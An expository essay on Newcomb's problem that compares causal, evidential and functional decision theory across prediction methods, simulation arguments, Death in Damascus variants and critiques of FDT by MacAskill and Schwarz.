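It is easy to break by accident the earlier condition that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change how far she trusts the forecast. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, who favour one-boxing, about a game show with a Predictor called Cassandra who is right 99 percent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. The contestant takes both boxes and wins $1,000. Neal thinks the story is meant to mock two-boxers. But this contestant has just heard her classmates scoff at someone for one-boxing, so she can work out before she chooses that her opaque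 box is almost certainly empty, and EDT would also recommend taking both.

Neal's Predictor sorts people into groups using ordinary facts. One group might be people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no facts give 16 groups. None of these facts has to influence anyone's choice, as long as the groups differ in how often their members take one box. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if every group took one box equally often, because groups of people differ in almost everything.

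The Predictor has to lie to learn how often each group one-boxes. People may not choose with real money as they say they would, so the Predictor tells a sample of them that an accurate Predictor has already forecast their choices, perhaps bribing others to vouch for this, and watches what they choose. If their choices aren't predictable enough to support the accuracy it announced, it tries a lower figure on new people. Eventually it should find a figure it can both announce and achieve, and from then on it can tell participants the truth.

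One of Neal's worked examples, scaled to 1,000 people, has a group of 800 in which 5 percent take one box and a group of 200 in which 55 percent do. That makes 150 one-boxers and 850 two-boxers. If the Predictor goes with the majority in each group, it correctly predicts 110 of the one-boxers (73.3 percent) and 760 of the two-boxers (89.4 percent). To make these rates equal, it forecasts one box for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It then correctly predicts 77.0 percent of both one-boxers and two-boxers, well above the 50.05 percent at which EDT starts to favour one box.

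The closest thing to real data comes from an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. Their 40 participants answered a Newcomb problem after dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas. Shafir and Tversky reported that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Neal notes that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy on new people, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. The stakes were only about a dollar.

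Neal shows that a participant should apply the Predictor's overall accuracy to herself if she has no idea which group she is in, even if she knows everything else about the method. She plausibly wouldn't know her group if it were based on brain volume or gene variants. If she knows her group and how often the Predictor forecasts one box for it, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

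Many cases fall in between. Suppose the Predictor's accuracy is 70 percent and two groups make up 80 and 20 percent of the population. Someone who knows she is in the smaller group, but not how either group tends to choose, should give the Predictor a 63.1 percent chance of being right about her. If she has firm opinions about how the groups choose, the figure can be much lower. In one of Neal's examples, it is 28.7 percent for a two-boxer.

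The forecast about her is based on what other people did before she arrived, so it would normally have been the same if her procedure had given a different output. But if those people decide by the same procedure, a different output would have changed their choices too, and so the forecast. FDT's advice therefore depends on why the members of a group choose alike. She should take both boxes if they have read the same books or share a temperament, but she has a reason to take one if they are all followers of FDT working through the same argument.

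### Neal's case for two boxes

Neal argues that participants should take both boxes from a Predictor who uses group statistics. To make this easier to see, he describes a version in which the Predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise fills none. Suppose the participants know that 80 percent of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice.

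A typical participant who at first thinks it equally likely that most people take one box or that most take two should treat her own choice as a sample of one. If she takes one box, she should be 80 percent confident that most people would do the same and that her opaque box is full. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But within any population, either everyone's opaque box is full or nobody's is, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better on average only if we compare people from different populations. In Neal's example the population is the adults of Toronto, and a Torontonian can't change how the rest of the city chooses by taking one box.

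In the ordinary problem, the forecasts vary from person to person, but Neal thinks the same sorts of causes link them to people's choices. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry. The Predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A participant doesn't know how any of this is connected with her choice, but Neal thinks that if she learned all the details, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this is true whatever the details are, she should take both boxes even without knowing them. He suspects that many people one-box because there are too many possible causes to picture. Susan's case is easier to think about because she either has the lesion or doesn't.

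A follower of EDT can resist the last step as Ahmed did, by saying that learning the details would change what her act is evidence for. But she then gives up $1,000 in the impersonal game, where everyone around her who took both boxes is sure to do better than she does. Neal's argument is much less of a problem for FDT, since its followers would usually take both boxes from this Predictor too.

### Reading character and reading code

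A shrewd judge of character, such as the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, picks up a mixture of signs. A traveller may have had an honest face since childhood, whether or not he was going to pay. He may also look uneasy because he has thought ahead to reaching the city and realised that he won't pay. If his decision procedure had told him to pay, he would not have looked uneasy for that reason.

We therefore need to know how often the judge's forecast follows the decision. Suppose someone like the driver fills the boxes, and her forecast follows the agent's decision in one case in ten and is otherwise based on the agent's general appearance. Under FDT, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by ten percentage points. That increase is worth $100,000 in expectation, and one-boxing costs $1,000.

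If the agent is a computer program, the Predictor can read its code. A Predictor who works out the program's choice from the code would have made a different forecast if the program had been going to choose differently. A Predictor who looks only at the programmer's name would, like the gene tester, have made the same forecast either way. The Predictor's own program need not resemble the agent's, just as two programs can sort a list by different methods and always get the same result.

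CDT and FDT disagree most clearly about a Predictor who proves what a program will do without running it. FDT recommends taking one box because the proof depends on the program's output, while CDT recommends taking two because the Predictor finished the proof before the program chose.

Neal points out that a Predictor could also copy the program and predict its choice perfectly by running the copy on a faster computer in an identical artificial environment. He sets this case aside because he thinks Newcomb's problem is about how humans should decide, and because it is unclear whether the program and its copy would be two conscious beings or one.

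### The possibility that you are the simulation

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson (2005) argues that a Predictor who never makes a mistake must be running a copy of you. He imagines you standing in front of the boxes, remembering a counsellor and some candy bars from summer camp. You count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", get 27, and take one box because 27 is odd. Anyone who could forecast that could forecast anything else about you, so the Predictor's model must be so detailed that you can't tell whether you are the person or the model. If you are the model, your choice determines whether the real box gets the million. Aaronson concludes that you should take one box, and that you can do so without believing that the future affects the past.

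In the comments, one reader objected that the Predictor only has to forecast a single choice, which may involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any memory you liked. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited powers of thought, could base a decision on anything at all. Aaronson then clarified that the Predictor need only reproduce whatever might affect your choice, at least at the moment you make it.

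Someone else thought it simpler to assume that the boxes can change after you choose, especially if you may be living in a simulation. Aaronson replied that even a simulated you wants the real you to earn as much as possible, and that boxes in the real world obey ordinary physical laws.

The most interesting objection supposes that Aaronson's argument becomes famous. The Predictor could then check whether people know and accept the argument instead of simulating them. It would predict that those who do will take one box, and they would then be better off taking both. Aaronson replied only with a joke. The objection shows that a good record is not enough to establish that the Predictor uses simulations. But a Predictor that relied on this shortcut would start making mistakes as soon as people noticed it and took both boxes.

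Neal published a version of the idea in 2006 and now gives it in much more detail. He thinks that accuracy of, say, 99.99 percent would require simulation, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. He concedes that such simulations may be impossible, because quantum physics rules out a perfect copy and a small error could change the mind of someone who is wavering.

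If the Predictor can do it, though, a participant has to consider two possibilities. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000, whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box makes the real participant $1,000,000 better off, whatever the real participant does. Two-boxing is no longer better in every state of the world. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, CDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

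½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The odds need not be even for CDT to recommend one box, as long as the probability that she is the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001. At even odds, EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 times the Predictor's accuracy. This is nearly twice CDT's margin when the simulation is good, because EDT also counts the other participant's likely choice of one box.

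The argument requires the simulated participant to care what happens to the real one. If she cared only about herself, she would ignore the possibility that she is the simulation, because the simulation will soon end whatever she does, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who is almost identical to the real participant and who, for all she knows, is the real participant. The argument also requires that she can't tell whether she is simulated. If she could, she would take one box inside the simulation and both outside it.

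Neal allows the participant and her simulation to choose differently. In one variation, the Predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, and the real and simulated participants can all randomise. Each of them should then take one box with a probability of about 99.98 percent. An occasional two-boxer among the simulations rarely changes the majority, and the real participant sometimes collects the extra $1,000. On average, this strategy earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

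One could object that this is not Newcomb's problem, because a participant who might be the simulation can't be sure that the Predictor has already filled the boxes. Neal says that if we rule the case out for this reason, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect Predictor is impossible. If we allow it, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. He concludes that either way, the appeal of one-boxing with a nearly perfect Predictor is no reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

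This conclusion holds only if there is no other way to make nearly perfect forecasts. A Predictor can prove what some computer programs will do, and nobody knows whether a comparable shortcut exists for people. Neal also accepts that if a simulation would not be conscious, a participant who knows she is conscious should treat it like a forecast from group statistics and take both boxes. FDT recommends taking one box whether or not the simulation is conscious, because either way the forecast depends on the output of her decision procedure.

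### Does FDT's advice change at an arbitrary point?

The theories' advice changes at different points in this range of methods. The table assumes that the Predictor is accurate enough that EDT recommends taking only one box when the agent's choice is good evidence about the forecast.

| Basis of the forecast | Would a different output have changed it? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene or nationality | No | Two boxes | Two if she knows the trait or can feel its effect, otherwise one | Two boxes |
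| Group statistics | Not unless the people sampled share her procedure | Two boxes | One, unless she knows what the Predictor forecasts for her group | Usually two |
| Character | Sometimes | Two boxes | One box | One if it happens often enough |
| Proof from code | Yes | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Simulation | Yes | One if she may be the simulation and cares about the real participant | One box | One box |

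MacAskill objects that FDT would recommend two boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, because most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their decision procedure. The Predictor might go by nationality or past choices, or paint the transparent box your favourite colour because it knows you will find that hard to resist. Yet the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason for adopting FDT. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, suggested that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the Predictor worked.

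His other objection is that FDT's advice changes abruptly at an arbitrary point. Suppose some physical condition, like the lesion, makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose an onlooker checks for the condition and puts the money in. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to recommend taking one box in this case, because someone is now making a prediction, but he doesn't see why that should matter so much. The onlooker might only half understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. He also imagines making the condition gradually more complicated until it amounts to a full Predictor. At some stage, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

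A supporter of FDT can reply that the onlooker makes no difference. She is checking for a condition that would have been there whatever the agent's procedure recommended, so the agent should take both boxes, however well the onlooker understands her job. On this view, the advice should change only where the agent's choice starts to determine the forecast.

This can happen gradually. Let r be the probability that the forecast follows the output of the agent's procedure, and suppose that otherwise it would have been the same whatever the output was. The advantage of one-boxing is then

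r × $1,000,000 − $1,000

FDT's advice changes when r is 0.001, but the two options are worth almost the same near that threshold. One-boxing is $100 worse when r is 0.0009 and $100 better when r is 0.0011. The other theories have similar thresholds. EDT's advice depends on the Predictor's accuracy, and CDT's changes when there is a 0.1 percent chance that the Predictor will wait to see what the agent does before it fills the box.

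That deals with uncertainty about how a Predictor works, but MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours would not. It might be computing something different, or it might use the minus sign to mean "positive". He thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which of these it is doing.

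A supporter of FDT can say that it doesn't matter, because anyone who knows the convention can read one calculator's answer off the other. Similarly, an agent needs only a reliable way to get from her output to the forecast. MacAskill warns that if we are generous enough about such correspondences, part of the US economy might turn out to be running the agent's algorithm. To avoid this, FDT could count only correspondences that the agent can find and test, for example by changing how some people decide and seeing whether the forecasts follow. Yudkowsky and Soares do not give this rule, so the objection exposes a gap in FDT as they present it.

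With this rule, FDT would give the same advice as CDT whenever the agent could find no such correspondence. As MacAskill says, it would recommend taking both boxes for most Predictors that anyone could build today. But the carriers in the opening experiment show why a one-boxer should care how the prediction is made. The gene tester had a 99 percent record, and the hundred carriers who took one box because of that record got nothing.

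## Calculating choices when the prediction is hidden

Once we know how the Predictor makes its forecast, we can draw the problem as a graph and compute what each theory recommends. The calculation is simplest when the agent chooses before seeing anything that depends on the forecast, as in Newcomb's problem with an opaque box.

### Drawing the graph

A causal graph has a node for each fact that matters and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. To draw one, we start with the payoff, ask what determines it, and then ask the same about each answer. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on the agent's act and on the contents of the opaque box. The contents depend on the forecast. The forecast depends on whatever the Predictor detected in the agent, which we can call her predisposition, and her act depends on the same thing. The graph therefore has two paths:

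predisposition → act → payoff

predisposition → forecast → opaque box → payoff

The act and the forecast are correlated only because both depend on the agent's predisposition. The graph has no arrow from the act to the forecast, because the forecast came first, and none from the forecast to the act, because the agent hasn't seen the forecast. The graph also needs probabilities. Here, the forecast has a 99 percent chance of matching her predisposition, whichever predisposition she has.

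### Three ways to suppose a choice

Each theory has the agent suppose that she makes a certain choice and then work out how well she would do. The theories differ in what else changes under the supposition. In notation close to that of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a paper by Levinstein and Soares, the value of choosing a is:

EDT: Σ P(s | act = a) × u(a, s)

CDT: Σ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)

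FDT: Σ P(s | do(output = a)) × u(a, s)

As before, each sum runs over the possible states s of the world. Only the probabilities differ.

EDT conditions on the act. The agent treats "I take one box" as evidence and revises her beliefs about everything correlated with it, including the causes of her act. Conditioning removes no arrows from the causal graph, so evidence can pass from effects to causes as well as from causes to effects.

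CDT uses the "do" operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to represent interventions. To apply do(act = one box), we delete every arrow that points into the act, set the act to "one box", and recalculate only the variables that the act affects. The result is what we would expect if someone outside the problem had forced the agent to take one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we should suspect that she had a good reason. Perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if we instead imagine her taking the $1 while her surroundings stay as they are, she ends up $99 worse off.

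FDT also uses the do operator, but on a different node. It sets the node at the top of the graph, which now stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure. Written in full, this node is FDT(P, G, x), the result of running FDT on the agent's probabilities P, her graph G and her observations x. The graph therefore contains a node for a calculation that takes the graph as an input. This is harmless, because a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself, and the agent can include the node without knowing its value.

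The arrows out of this node represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Two working calculators will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, if a calculator in Paris had displayed a different number, a scribe copying from it would have written a different number. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

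The three formulas give the same values when every correlation between the agent's act and the rest of the world is due to the act's effects. Most everyday decisions are at least roughly like this, so the theories usually agree.

### Newcomb's problem

Under EDT, an agent who supposes that she takes one box infers that she is predisposed to do so, and therefore that the forecast was probably one box. The probability that the box is full rises to 0.99. Under CDT, the intervention cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act, so the act carries no information about the forecast. The probability that the box is full stays at q, her prior probability. Under FDT, the intervention sets the top node and cuts neither arrow below it. The act and the forecast both change, and the probability is again 0.99.

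These probabilities give the expected values calculated earlier. Under EDT and FDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Under CDT, taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of q.

A follower of FDT can foresee that she will take one box, so she is 99 percent sure that it is full. She still doesn't take both, because when she considers doing so, she supposes that her procedure gives a different output. Under that supposition, the Predictor, who is good at working out her procedure's output, probably left the box empty. She imagines the forecast changing along with her act, but she doesn't think that her act causes the forecast.

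EDT uses conditional probabilities, which depend on what the agent already expects of herself. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, then "I take one box" has probability zero, and the usual definition gives no value for probabilities conditional on it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she will then take both boxes, whatever else she believes. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many philosophers reject this definition for events of probability zero. He adds that even if one option had no defined value, it wouldn't follow that the other was better.

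A second example from Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't require certainty. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be a sign that a ray has struck her, and she would expect to end up $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be true. An agent who believed that she almost always takes the $100 would keep taking it, for the same reason. EDT supports either habit once the agent has it, whereas CDT and FDT recommend the $100 in both cases.

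### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

This version of Newcomb's problem doesn't need a Predictor. An agent and her exact psychological copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's act in place of the contents of the opaque box. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems are the same.

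In the graph, the agent's act and the copy's act both depend on the procedure they share, and the payoff depends on both acts. CDT cuts the arrow from that procedure to the agent's act. The chance that the copy cooperates is then the same whichever act the agent considers, and defecting is worth $1,000 more. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000.

Under EDT, cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too. Under FDT, the agent supposes that the shared procedure outputs "cooperate", which determines what both the agent and the copy do. Under both theories, the expected value is $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, so agents who follow either one cooperate and receive $1,000,000.

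In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli use this problem to show more exactly where FDT and CDT differ. They give every node in the causal graph an extra parent, representing the rule that sets its value. The extra parent of the agent's act is her decision rule, which in this problem is her disposition. The Predictor's forecast depends on that rule and not on the act.

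A theory could intervene on the decision rule, as FDT does, but draw arrows only for ordinary physical causes. In Newcomb's problem, this theory recommends taking one box, because a different rule would have caused a different forecast. But it recommends defecting against a copy. In this version of the problem, both agents run the same source code, which causes each to have her rule, so changing the physical rule in one agent doesn't change the other's.

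To get cooperation, the agent must suppose the same change in how the shared code works everywhere it runs. MacDermott and colleagues call the arrows for this supposition logical rather than physical. FDT needs logical arrows against a copy but not in Newcomb's problem, because there the Predictor examines the agent herself.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this problem popular in 1978 with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

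In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death works from an appointment book that rests on perfect forecasts of where people will go. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. Her payoffs are:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Under EDT, staying means Death will be in Damascus and fleeing means he will be in Aleppo. The agent therefore compares $0 with −$1,000 and stays. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives the same answer for a formal model with different numbers, because an agent who cannot escape Death can still save the cost of the trip. FDT also recommends staying, because changing the output of the agent's procedure changes both where she goes and what is in the book.

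CDT is harder to apply. Let p be the probability that Death goes to Damascus. Death has already made his plans, so intervening on the act leaves p alone. The agent survives by staying if Death goes to Aleppo, and by fleeing if he goes to Damascus. Staying is worth

(1 − p) × $1,000,000

and fleeing is worth

p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the box was full didn't affect CDT's advice. Here p does matter, and because Death's forecasts are perfect, it must equal the agent's own probability that she will stay. Whichever she expects to do, she has a reason to do the other. If she is sure she will stay, fleeing is worth $999,000 and staying nothing. If she is sure she will flee, staying is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing would lose her $1,000.

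Yudkowsky and Soares list four ways her deliberation might end. She could ride to Aleppo while still believing she will stay. She could keep revising her belief until Death arrives. She could give up at some point and act on her last belief. Or she could settle into a state of uncertainty about what she will do, in which neither option looks better.

The philosopher James Joyce defends the last of these, using a model of deliberation due to Brian Skyrms. Suppose that the agent starts out 90 percent confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. She knows that she tends to do what looks best, so this comparison makes her more confident that she will flee. But that makes it more likely that Death will be in Aleppo, and she has to calculate again. If she adjusts her confidence gradually, she ends up where the two options have equal value:

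(1 − p) × $1,000,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

$1,001,000 = p × $2,000,000

p = 0.5005

At this point, each option is worth $499,500 under CDT. The probability of staying is slightly above one half because fleeing costs $1,000, so the options are equal in value only if Death is slightly more likely to be in Damascus.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do once she has reached this belief. Joyce thinks she may go to either city. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar view of deliberation, thinks CDT settles only what she should believe. If she can decide by a mental coin toss, she will want a coin that has her stay with a probability of 0.5005. Death can foresee this kind of toss, so she dies either way, and 49.95 percent of the time she also pays $1,000 to flee. Her average payoff is −$499.50.

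Huttegger developed the same model of deliberation into a defence of EDT descended from the tickle defence. On this account, EDT and CDT should come to give the same advice as the agent learns about her own inclinations. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) argues that the two theories can be reconciled in this problem only under questionable assumptions. Without those assumptions, EDT recommends staying.

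### Refusing a random coin

Losing $1,000 matters little to someone about to die. Arif Ahmed devised a variation in which more is at stake. Before the agent decides, someone offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, the toss decides whether she stays or flees. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it raises her chance of survival from zero to one half.

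CDT nevertheless recommends refusing. Since the coin is equally likely to send her to either city, CDT values it at the average of staying and fleeing, minus the dollar. The values of staying and fleeing add up to $999,000 whatever p is, so their average is $499,500 and the coin is worth $499,499. At least one of the two cities must be worth $499,500 or more, so CDT always rates one of them at least $1 above the coin.

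CDT values the coin correctly. A buyer survives half the time and pays the $1,000 to flee half the time, which leaves her with $499,499 on average. But CDT values staying and fleeing without the coin at about half a million dollars each, although the agent is certain that she will get nothing by staying and lose $1,000 by fleeing. She therefore turns down the coin and chooses one of those options instead.

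Her reasoning has some basis, though. Death is in only one of the two cities, and if she went to the other she would be sure to survive without paying for a coin. Afterwards, she could truthfully say that she had had this option. Schwarz doesn't accept that CDT gets the case wrong, and says that most causal decision theorists would agree with him. But the agent can't tell which city is safe, and she knows that whichever one she picks without the coin will be the wrong one. It is hard to see why the existence of a safe city should matter more to her than an even chance of living.

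Levinstein and Soares accept that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin. They therefore describe another problem, Death on Olympus, in which every standard version does worse than its rivals. Here survival is worth $1,000, and travelling to Aleppo is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500 overall, and surviving there is worth −$1.

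| | Death goes to Aleppo | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is going, Olympus pays less than either Aleppo or Damascus, so CDT rules it out however the agent deliberates, and she dies in one of the cities with nothing. Followers of EDT and FDT know that Death will be wherever they go, so they climb Olympus and get $500.

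### The results together

The table gives each theory's choice and average payoff. The entries hold if Newcomb's Predictor is 99 percent accurate, the copy is exact, and a follower of CDT in Damascus chooses at random with the probabilities above.

| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Death in Damascus | Death in Damascus with a random coin for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes: $11,000 | Defect: $1,000 | Stay with probability 0.5005: −$499.50 | Refuse the coin: −$499.50 |
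| EDT | One box: $990,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 | Stay: $0 | Buy the coin: $499,499 |
| FDT | One box: $990,000 | Cooperate: $1,000,000 | Stay: $0 | Buy the coin: $499,499 |

The rows for EDT and FDT are the same because the correlation in all of these problems comes from the output of the agent's procedure. The two theories can differ when it comes from something else, such as a gene or the lesion in the smoking lesion problem.

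*Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a case of this kind that Joyce had used earlier. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10 and missing is worth −30, because he would take revenge on the country if you missed. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eighty percent of people with the lesion shoot, and those who shoot always miss. Ten percent of people without it shoot, and those who shoot always hit.

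Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so under EDT shooting is worth about −16.7 and you should not shoot. Under CDT, shooting is worth 2 if you put your chance of having the lesion at 20 percent. But the more confident you become that you will shoot, the more likely you are to have the lesion. Your deliberation settles when that chance reaches 25 percent, where shooting is worth 0.

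We can't draw the graph for FDT from this description. A lesion can't change what a fixed function yields for a fixed input, so it must affect people in some other way. Levinstein and Soares suppose that a hard-wired impulse sometimes overrides FDT's advice, equally often in people with and without the lesion. Your chance of having the lesion is then still 20 percent when FDT is in control, and FDT recommends shooting. They concede that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. They also say that the right choice might change if we filled in the details differently.

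### Supposing that a function gave another output

FDT's advice depends on which arrows leave the output node. Pearl worked out how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this gap as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Part of the problem is that a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If the agent's procedure outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a supposition that could not have been true a counterpossible.

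Schwarz doubts that we have any good account of how to reason from an impossible supposition. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, for instance by supposing that there is a largest prime and deriving a contradiction. In such proofs, they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked the same way, the agent could conclude that if her procedure yielded "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars.

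Schwarz also argues that the agent's probabilities would become incoherent. When the agent supposes that her procedure gives a different output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic entails that the procedure doesn't give that output, so she would be certain of contradictory claims. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by Joyce, which derives expected value maximisation from simpler conditions on preference, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

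He also worries about how far the supposition reaches. The supposition is about a function, so it applies whenever and wherever anyone computes that function. If the agent supposes that the function gives a different output in one problem, it isn't clear whether she may assume that its outputs in other problems stay the same. If she may not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

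Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of worry that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. They add that the agent need only answer a narrow question, such as how a forecast would change if her procedure gave a different output, and that people seem able to do this. The comparison is limited because a mathematician reasoning about an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, whereas a follower of FDT can usually work out that her theory recommends taking one box. She must then suppose something she knows is false and use only some of its consequences.

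Schwarz suggests that the agent make a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses one box in this problem". This could have been true, since such agents exist. If she were one of them, a Predictor who examined her would probably have forecast one box. She therefore gets FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem without having to suppose anything mathematically impossible.

The graphs of MacDermott and colleagues show why this suggestion doesn't fully work for a supporter of FDT. When you suppose that you are a different kind of agent, you in effect intervene on your decision rule and follow the physical arrows. Your copy is a separate person, so she would still be the kind of agent she is, and you would have no reason to cooperate with her. You could suppose instead that everyone with your code is a different kind of agent, but then you would need to know who counts as having your code.

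### When two processes compute the same function

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes two calculators that differ only in when they display a minus sign. MacAskill argues that if nothing in the machines settles whether they run the same algorithm, nothing in a Predictor that simulates you settles whether it ran yours. Your choice under FDT then depends on how the Predictor's symbols are interpreted: you should take one box if it ran your algorithm and two if it ran a different one. Until someone explains when one process subjunctively depends on another, MacAskill regards FDT as a "promissory note" and not yet a theory.

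Demski, who defends theories of this family, replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because FDT was meant to cover several related theories. He also thinks other theories face similar trouble. EDT, for example, runs into serious problems when the agent is a computer program that can prove too much about what it will do. This point about EDT is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing account for FDT.

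Under a 2026 proposal, two processes count as equivalent if we can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other so that the results always match. People can build and check such a translation without settling what either process is really computing. The two calculators pass this test, since we only have to add or remove a minus sign.

Under this proposal, the agent decides in four steps:

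1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. She looks for likely equivalences between her own decision procedure and processes elsewhere in the world.
3. For each one, she finds the output that would be best if it also fixed the output of the equivalent process, and she allows for the chance that the equivalence is not real.
4. She adopts the best of these outputs if it is worth more than CDT's choice, and otherwise does as CDT recommends.

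She can search for equivalences with ordinary methods. Identical code on two machines should give the same results unless the hardware fails. When she can't look inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for one where its output differs from hers. She can test a Predictor with randomised trials to check that its forecasts follow people's decisions and not their genes. MacAskill warned that part of the US economy might turn out to be running the agent's algorithm, but nobody has found a match like that which an agent could use.

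This solves the calculator problem, because the agent no longer needs to know what either calculator is really computing. But an agent who fails to find a genuine equivalence will take both boxes even when the Predictor simulates her perfectly, and two agents in the same situation may be right to choose differently because one is better at searching for equivalences.

The proposal also only partly deals with impossible suppositions. When the agent considers an output she won't give, she still assumes that it would determine the output of an equivalent process. She avoids contradictions by following the procedure's fixed steps and drawing no further conclusions. That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't explain why those conclusions are the right ones to draw.

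### Learning the arrows from experiments

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories by the evidence an agent would need to use them. An agent can use EDT by watching similar people face the problem and recording what they choose and earn. CDT requires a randomised trial in which someone assigns acts to people and the Predictor cannot foresee the assignments. Intervening on decision rules in the physical graph requires a trial that assigns rules at random, much like the one in which we persuaded a hundred carriers of a gene to take one box. Nobody can say what trial would reveal FDT's logical arrows, even in principle.

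They suggest that an agent could instead condition on her decision rule, which requires only observation. In their view, this would differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers already suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. But the gene tester seems well enough defined, and the difference would matter there. If the gene affects which rule people follow, a one-boxing rule is evidence that the agent lacks the gene. An agent who conditions on her rule would therefore take one box, even though her decision could not have changed the Predictor's forecast.

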